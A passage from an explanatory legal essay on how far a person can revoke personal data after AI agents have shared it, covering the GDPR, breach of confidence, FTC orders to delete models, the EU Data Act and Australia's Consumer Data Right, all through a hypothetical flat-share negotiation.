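In March 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Observer* reported, with Wylie as a main source, that copies still existed, and the *Times* had seen some of the raw data. That July, Britain's data protection regulator reported evidence that other parties and systems also held copies or parts of the data, which cast doubt on the certificates. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that it had been a mistake to consider the case closed on Cambridge Analytica's word.

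Cambridge Analytica announced in May 2018 that it was closing. The British regulator fined Facebook £500,000. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission over this and other privacy failures. It also agreed to pay $100 million to settle with the financial regulator, which said that for two years after learning of the misuse, Facebook had told investors only that data might be misused. A class action by users later cost it another $725 million. Kogan and Nix settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete the data they still had.

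The largest payments came from the company that had accepted the deletion certificates, and regulators and users had to force it to pay. Some of the people who signed may have believed what they wrote, since a firm can lose track of its own copies. But Facebook asked for the certificates after the data had spread, from people who had already received it against the rules, and didn't inspect their systems before the story broke. Ana should get Ben's promise before disclosure, along with a right for an independent auditor to inspect his agent's records if she finds signs of misuse. An audit could still miss a memory stick, but it might find copies that Ben or his provider had overlooked.

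### People who never signed

Facebook's rules bound Kogan as a developer, but the data then went to people who had made no such agreement when they received it. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler explain that a contract ordinarily can't be enforced against outsiders, a principle called privity. Likewise, if Ben's landlord has Ana's diagnosis but never accepted her terms, she has no contract claim against him, even if Ben broke a promise by forwarding it.

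Ana can sue Ben for that, but a judgment is worth little if he has no money. She may also have a claim against someone who knew about Ben's promise and persuaded him to break it, but that wouldn't cover a landlord who simply opened an email. Term 2 is meant to prevent this by requiring the landlord to accept Ana's terms before he receives anything, but it fails if Ben's agent forwards the diagnosis anyway.

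Ben's provider is also outside the contract, and it holds most of the copies. Ben can promise to use every deletion option the provider gives him, but he can't commit the provider to clearing its logs. Ana therefore needs the provider's own agreement, through something like MyTerms or a common set of terms. Otherwise, any claim she has against the provider or the landlord must rest on duties the law imposes without a contract.

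## What the law can order after revocation

Some legal duties apply even to people who never agreed to them. Which ones can help Ana depends on who holds her data, because the law has different rules for Ben as a private person, for the company that runs his agent, and for the landlord.

The broadest of these duties come from the GDPR. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the articles discussed here have the same numbers in both. Most of the duties fall on controllers, the people or companies that decide why and how to process personal data. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer.

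Withdrawing consent under Article 7(3) stops future processing that depends on the consent. Article 17 provides the right to erasure. After a withdrawal, the main condition for erasure is that the controller has no other legal basis for processing the data, according to *Newsletter 1120* from the German law firm Brandi. Other bases include a legal duty and a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud. The controller has a month to tell Ana what it has done and can take two more if her request is complex, so if she writes on 5 March, she may have to wait until 5 June.

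### Ben himself

The GDPR probably doesn't bind Ben. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a private person's "purely personal or household activity", meaning activity with no connection to a profession or business. EU judges read the exemption narrowly. They refused it in 2003 to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

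Ben would therefore lose the exemption if he posted Ana's diagnosis online. Looking for someone to share his home is probably a household activity, although the rent gives Ana an argument that it isn't. If he let out rooms for a living, he would be an ordinary controller.

English law offers her another route, breach of confidence, and one of its leading cases is about failed negotiations. In *Coco v Clark* (1969), an engineer had shown a manufacturer his design for a moped engine. The talks broke down, and the manufacturer built an engine of its own. The judge, Robert Megarry, set out three requirements:

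1. The information is confidential in nature.
2. The receiver got it in circumstances that put him under a duty of confidence. The test is whether a reasonable person in his place would have realised this.
3. He used it without permission, normally to the other person's harm.

Coco failed to get a temporary injunction because his evidence was weak, but the manufacturer agreed to set aside five shillings per engine until the trial.

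Ana's diagnosis easily meets the first two requirements. Her rent ceiling is a harder case, because her agent volunteered it to the other side in a negotiation, and Ben could say he was entitled to bargain with it. He would have more trouble explaining why he told her next landlord. In both cases his duty began when he received the information, so Ana doesn't strictly need to revoke anything. Her message still helps, because afterwards Ben can't claim he thought she didn't mind.

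Ben can also be liable if he misuses the information unknowingly. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor described a carpet grip to a company during talks that failed. The company later launched a similar grip, honestly believing the idea was its own. The Court of Appeal held that its staff had unconsciously used the inventor's information and that the company had to pay him. On that reasoning, Ben might be liable even if his agent retrieved Ana's ceiling from memory without being asked.

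A judge can forbid further use, order Ben to destroy documents, and award damages. Judges can also grant a "springboard" injunction, which temporarily stops a recipient from exploiting a head start gained from confidential information. Of these remedies, it comes closest to removing the information's influence, but it is meant for disputes between business rivals, and few judges would grant one to lower the rent on one room.

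Ana could also sue over the diagnosis for misuse of private information, which requires no earlier relationship between the parties. The model Naomi Campbell established this in 2004, when she won £3,500 after the *Daily Mirror* published details of her treatment for drug addiction.

Trade secrets law adds little for her. An EU directive of 2016, and similar rules in Britain and the United States, protect information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Judges can order an infringer to destroy files and stop selling goods that benefited significantly from the secret. A relocation company's client list could qualify, but one tenant's rent ceiling probably wouldn't, especially if her agent had mentioned it to forty landlords.

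### The German photograph case

The closest precedent for Ana's photograph is a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in October 2015. A professional photographer had taken many pictures of a woman during their relationship. According to Bachmeier's account of the earlier appeal, *Koblenz Appeal Court accepts claim that intimate images should be deleted* (2014), she had taken some of the intimate ones herself and given him digital copies. When the relationship ended, she asked him to delete everything. Both had meant the pictures for private use, so the dispute was about whether he could keep them.

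A German court ordered a man to delete the intimate images he held. *BGH* (Gounalakis, 2016), a law professor's note on the ruling, explains the judges' reasoning. Germany's statute on pictures of people allows the destruction of images that somebody made or used unlawfully, but merely possessing an image doesn't count as using it. The judges relied instead on the general right of personality, which the civil code protects. They held that possession alone can violate this right, since whoever controls such images can publish them at any time.

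The appeal court in Koblenz had reasoned that the woman withdrew her consent. The Federal Court found instead that she had limited it from the start, without saying so, to the length of the relationship, so the man's permission expired when they separated. Gounalakis adds that a person can also limit such consent to a place, a purpose or a type of storage. Ana could similarly argue that she sent her photograph so that Ben could decide about the room, and that his permission to keep it ended when the talks failed.

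Ana's case is harder because her photograph is an ordinary one. The judges did not weigh the man's interests against the woman's for intimate pictures, but a court has to weigh them for other pictures, and the woman lost that part of her case. *Court*, a news report (Knight, 2015), quotes the finding that everyday and holiday pictures of her fully dressed were less damaging. Ana may do better than the woman did, because Ben has no shared past to remember and little reason to keep a stranger's portrait. A German court might also extend the reasoning to Ana's diagnosis, but the ruling concerned only images.

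### The company that runs Ben's agent

Ben's exemption doesn't cover his provider. Recital 18 of the GDPR, which explains the exemption, says the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. But Ana's right to erasure under Article 17 applies only against controllers, so she needs to know whether the provider is one.

The EU's data protection supervisor and the data protection authorities of Britain, Spain and Turkey published papers on AI agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the British regulator, the ICO, insists that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It doubts that members of the public have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so it expects suppliers to make sure their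 products are suitable before selling them.

*Agentic artificial intelligence*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), compares an agent that arranges an employee's trip with a travel agency hired by the employer. The employer is the controller in both cases. The travel agency is a processor, and a company that supplies the whole agent as a service normally is too.

This comparison doesn't fully cover Ana's case, because it applies only when the customer is an organisation, which has to answer requests about the data. Ben's provider could say that it merely stores his agent's memory on his instructions and refer Ana to him. Since the GDPR doesn't bind Ben, nobody would then have to erase that memory at her request.

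The provider can't give this answer about data it uses for its own purposes. If it trains models on Ben's conversations, or keeps logs to detect abuse, it is the controller of those copies because it has decided why to process them. Some providers accept the role more widely. OpenAI's European privacy policy, for example, names its Irish company as the controller for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

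Withdrawing consent may be the wrong request even against a controller, because Ana gave her permission to Ben, and his provider probably never asked her for consent. If the provider relies on a legitimate interest instead, she has to object under Article 21. The provider must then erase the data unless it can show overriding reasons to keep it.

Ana's position is stronger for the diagnosis because it is health data, which the GDPR prohibits processing unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. A legitimate interest isn't one of those exceptions. The ICO expects explicit consent to be difficult to obtain for agents, and warns that their complicated data flows make it harder to remove information when somebody withdraws consent. Ana's letter should withdraw any consent, object to any other use, and ask for erasure, so that the provider can't reject it for relying on the wrong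 ground.

The provider then has to find the data. The AEPD wants companies to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights, including people whose details should never have been there. In July, France's AI and digital council (CIANum) noted in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that, with current systems, people may not know which agent collected a fact, where it is now, whether another service received it, or whom to ask. It recommends giving each agent its own memory and letting entries expire automatically.

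Ana should ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 before she asks for its erasure, because otherwise the provider may delete her only evidence of what it held. EU judges limited this right slightly in March 2026. They held in *Brillen Rottler* that a controller can object to a request that abuses the right for another purpose, according to *Lettre JTDIA 003 mai 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the French law firm Lexing. Ana would be using the right for its intended purpose, because she wants to know who has her diagnosis.

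### Orders to delete a model

If the provider has trained a model on Ana's diagnosis, erasing the conversation does not change the model. The clearest examples of orders that go further than erasure come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran an app called Ever that stored people's photographs. It had promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them indefinitely. It had also used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. A settlement that became final in 2021 required Everalbum to delete three things:

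- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them
- any face recognition models and algorithms that it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

The first two amount to erasing copies, including derived copies. The third comes as close to removing the photographs' influence as a regulator can, because without the model there are no later outputs for them to affect.

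The FTC imposed similar terms on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. The agency may be less willing to impose such terms now. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI development. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr order didn't involve deleting a model, but its cancellation suggests that the agency has become more reluctant to restrict AI products.

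Ana couldn't ask an American court for such an order herself, because private individuals can't sue under the statute the FTC used. The FTC would also be unlikely to make a company destroy a model with hundreds of millions of users because of one failed flat share. Everalbum's models were a more realistic target because the company had built them with pictures from its own app.

European regulators have similar powers. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, advised that they can order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully on personal data. This helps less when someone consents and later changes her mind, because under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If Ana had validly consented to training and the provider finished before she withdrew, the training was lawful, and she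 could challenge only what the model does with her data after that.

### How the EU may change these rules

In the EU, all of this may change soon. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to settle the text with Parliament.

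EU member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026) criticizes their position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, saying it often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

Under the Commission's original draft, a developer who found health data such as Ana's diagnosis in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead stop the data from appearing in the model's output. Ana's diagnosis would then not be erased, and at best it would not be used again.

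The package could also affect her ability to find out who has her data. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports that a study for the European trade unions' research institute found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The changes were still being planned when Turki wrote on 17 November.

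### The landlord and anyone after him

A landlord who lets property as a business can't claim the household exemption, so Ana can send him the same letter she sends the provider. If she doesn't know who he is, she can ask a controller that passed him her data. The EU Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a person who asks for access is generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients, not just a description such as "landlords".

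Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A Belgian dispute about telephone directories shows why this matters. A customer of the phone company Telenet asked Proximus, which published directories, to leave him out. Proximus changed his entry. Then Telenet sent a routine update that didn't mark his details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically listed him again. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000.

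The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in October 2022. The CJEU's *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (2022), its summary of the judgment, lists what Proximus should have done:

1. Treat the customer's message as a request for erasure.
2. Tell the other directories to which it had sent his details that he had withdrawn consent.
3. Tell Telenet, which had supplied the details, so that the next update would not restore them.
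4. Take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

Where several controllers rely on one consent, the customer has to contact only one of them to withdraw it. Arthur Cox's *Withdrawal of consent*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, points out that the judges went further than Article 19 by basing the duty to inform other controllers on Articles 5(2) and 24, which require a controller to comply with the GDPR and be able to demonstrate it. British courts can take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

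The third duty would help Ana, since an old backup or another agent's memory could restore her diagnosis, just as Telenet's update restored the phone number. But the duties bind controllers, and the landlord received the diagnosis through Ben's agent. If the agent forwarded it for a household purpose, Ben isn't obliged to tell the landlord that Ana has withdrawn permission. His provider may say that it only carried the message. Ana should therefore write to the landlord herself.

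In England, Ana's letter also means the landlord can no longer say he didn't know the diagnosis was confidential. A person who receives confidential information from someone else takes on a duty of confidence once he knows it is confidential, so Ana can ask a court to stop him from using or repeating the diagnosis. This partly fills a gap in contract law, which doesn't bind people who never signed. The duty also applies to private individuals whom the GDPR doesn't bind.

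### Laws designed for data that moves

Two newer laws were written for data that moves between companies at the customer's request. Both cover what happens after the recipient gets the data in more detail than the GDPR, which wasn't designed for one person's software handing data to another's.

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 to data from connected products, such as cars and smart locks. Suppose that Ana has a smart lock and lets a repair company receive its records of when the door opens. Under Article 6, the company may use them only for the agreed purpose and must erase them when it no longer needs them. Article 11 deals with misuse, for instance if the company obtained the data by deception, used it for an unauthorised purpose, or disclosed it unlawfully. It can then have to:

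- erase the data and every copy
- stop producing, selling or using goods, services and derived data that rest on what it learned
- tell the user about the misuse and what it has done to end it
- compensate whoever suffered from it.

The second duty applies only if there is a serious risk of significant harm or the measure is proportionate. It is a rare example of a statute expressly covering the removal of data's influence, because the company has to give up a product even if it contains none of the original records.

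Ana couldn't use Article 11 against Ben. It covers recipients who act in the course of business, and it applies to misuse, so changing her mind isn't enough. Three of her four items also didn't come from a connected product, and she chose the door code herself. The Digital Omnibus would also amend the Data Act, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), but the existing text still applied in early December.

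Australia's Consumer Data Right lets customers of banks and energy companies send their data to accredited firms, such as budgeting apps. It is closer to what Ana wants because withdrawing consent itself obliges the firm to delete or de-identify any data it no longer needs for a permitted purpose. The customer can ask for deletion. The law treats anything derived from the data, directly or indirectly, as though it were the original, so a budgeting app's note that a customer "can afford about £900" would need the same treatment as her bank statement. The firm must also tell contractors who hold copies to delete them.

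Revocation doesn't remove the influence of a customer's data, because de-identified data can still affect a firm's later decisions. A customer can also have her data sent to an accountant or a mortgage broker, who doesn't need accreditation and isn't bound by the scheme's deletion rules. Still, the scheme shows that legislators can make revocation cover derived copies if they decide in advance who may receive the data and require those firms to keep track of it. Agent providers could work under such a scheme, but Ben, as a private person, couldn't realistically get accreditation to look for a flatmate.

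### Why winning may not be enough

**Proof.** In most of these cases Ana has to prove that somebody holds or has used her data, and she can't do that if Ben has hidden a copy on a memory stick. A lawyer Knight interviewed about the German case said the authorities would struggle to check whether the photographer had kept secret copies, though he would face fines and damages if any surfaced.

A court order makes lying about deletion more dangerous. The deletion certificates Facebook obtained in the Cambridge Analytica affair were private documents, so lying in one was not contempt of court. But if an English judge orders Ben to confirm in a signed statement that he has deleted everything, and he knowingly lies, he commits contempt and can go to prison for up to two years. He may still get away with it, but keeping a stranger's picture on a memory stick is hardly worth that risk.

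Campbell won £3,500, but her lawyers' bills came to more than £1 million, much of which the newspaper had to pay. Ana's case would be far smaller, but lawyers could still cost her many times what she might recover, and if she lost, she might have to pay some of Ben's costs too. Suing may also require her to discuss her illness in a public courtroom, unless the judge agrees to keep her name secret. Complaining to a data protection regulator is free, but the regulator decides how far to investigate and has no power over Ben if he is exempt.

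**Anonymity.** Ana knows Ben's name, but agents could easily deal with each other through accounts that don't reveal their users' names. An English court can order a company that is innocently mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the person responsible. The claimant has to pay for those proceedings before suing that person, and the company may have no useful records, as Denuvo found when it tried to identify a game cracker.

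A company outside Europe may ignore a European order if it has no office or money there. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from pictures on the internet, and ordered it to delete people's data. Clearview has disputed their authority over it. American law may not give Ana another way to get her data deleted. California's privacy law, one of the strongest in the country, lets residents demand that a business delete information it collected from them. That right would not cover what a business learned about Ana from Ben's agent.

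### When a court orders the opposite

Sometimes a holder can't delete data after revocation because another legal duty requires keeping it. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the conversations as evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts but not business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

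If Ben had used ChatGPT to look for a flatmate that summer, he could have deleted Ana's diagnosis in good faith and OpenAI would still have kept it, even though neither of them was involved in the lawsuit. An American court order like this one doesn't automatically excuse a company under the GDPR, because the exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law (or British law, in Britain's version). An American judge can therefore forbid a provider to delete data that a European customer is entitled to have deleted.

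The GDPR also lets a holder refuse erasure if he needs the data to make or defend a legal claim. This protects the landlord who turned Ana down and fears a discrimination complaint. In England she would normally have six months to bring a housing discrimination claim, so he has good reason to keep the exchange at least that long. If Ana threatens to sue while demanding that he delete everything, she strengthens his case for refusing.

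As a compromise, Article 18 lets a person ask a controller to restrict its use of their data in certain circumstances. The controller keeps the data but can use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims. For an agent's memory, this would mean moving the messages to an archive from which the agent can't retrieve them. The agent would stop using Ana's messages now, and she could ask for erasure when the six months were over. She may prefer this to immediate erasure, since the messages are her evidence too.

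### What Ana can get for each item

The table assumes that Ben is exempt from the GDPR and that the landlord and the provider are controllers of the copies they hold. The remedies against Ben come from English law unless otherwise stated.

| Item | Against Ben | Against the provider and the landlord | Degree of revocation she can realistically reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door code | An injunction if he threatens to use it, but changing the code is quicker | Erasure under the GDPR, though an old code is harmless | No further access, by changing the code |
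| Rent ceiling | An injunction for breach of confidence, if he should have realised that the figure was confidential | Erasure under the GDPR, after an objection if they don't rely on consent | No further use by Ben, if she can detect it; erasure of the copies the others can find. The higher rent for the next applicant probably stays |
| Diagnosis | An injunction and damages for breach of confidence or misuse of private information; a court can also order him to destroy records | Erasure under the GDPR, unless they need the data for a legal claim; restriction until then | No further use by Ben; erasure of copies by the others, possibly after a delay. Removal of influence only if a regulator orders the deletion of a model |
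| Photograph | In Germany, deletion if her interests outweigh his; in England, misuse of private information, which is harder to establish for an ordinary portrait | Erasure under the GDPR | Erasure of the copies that they admit to having or that she can trace |
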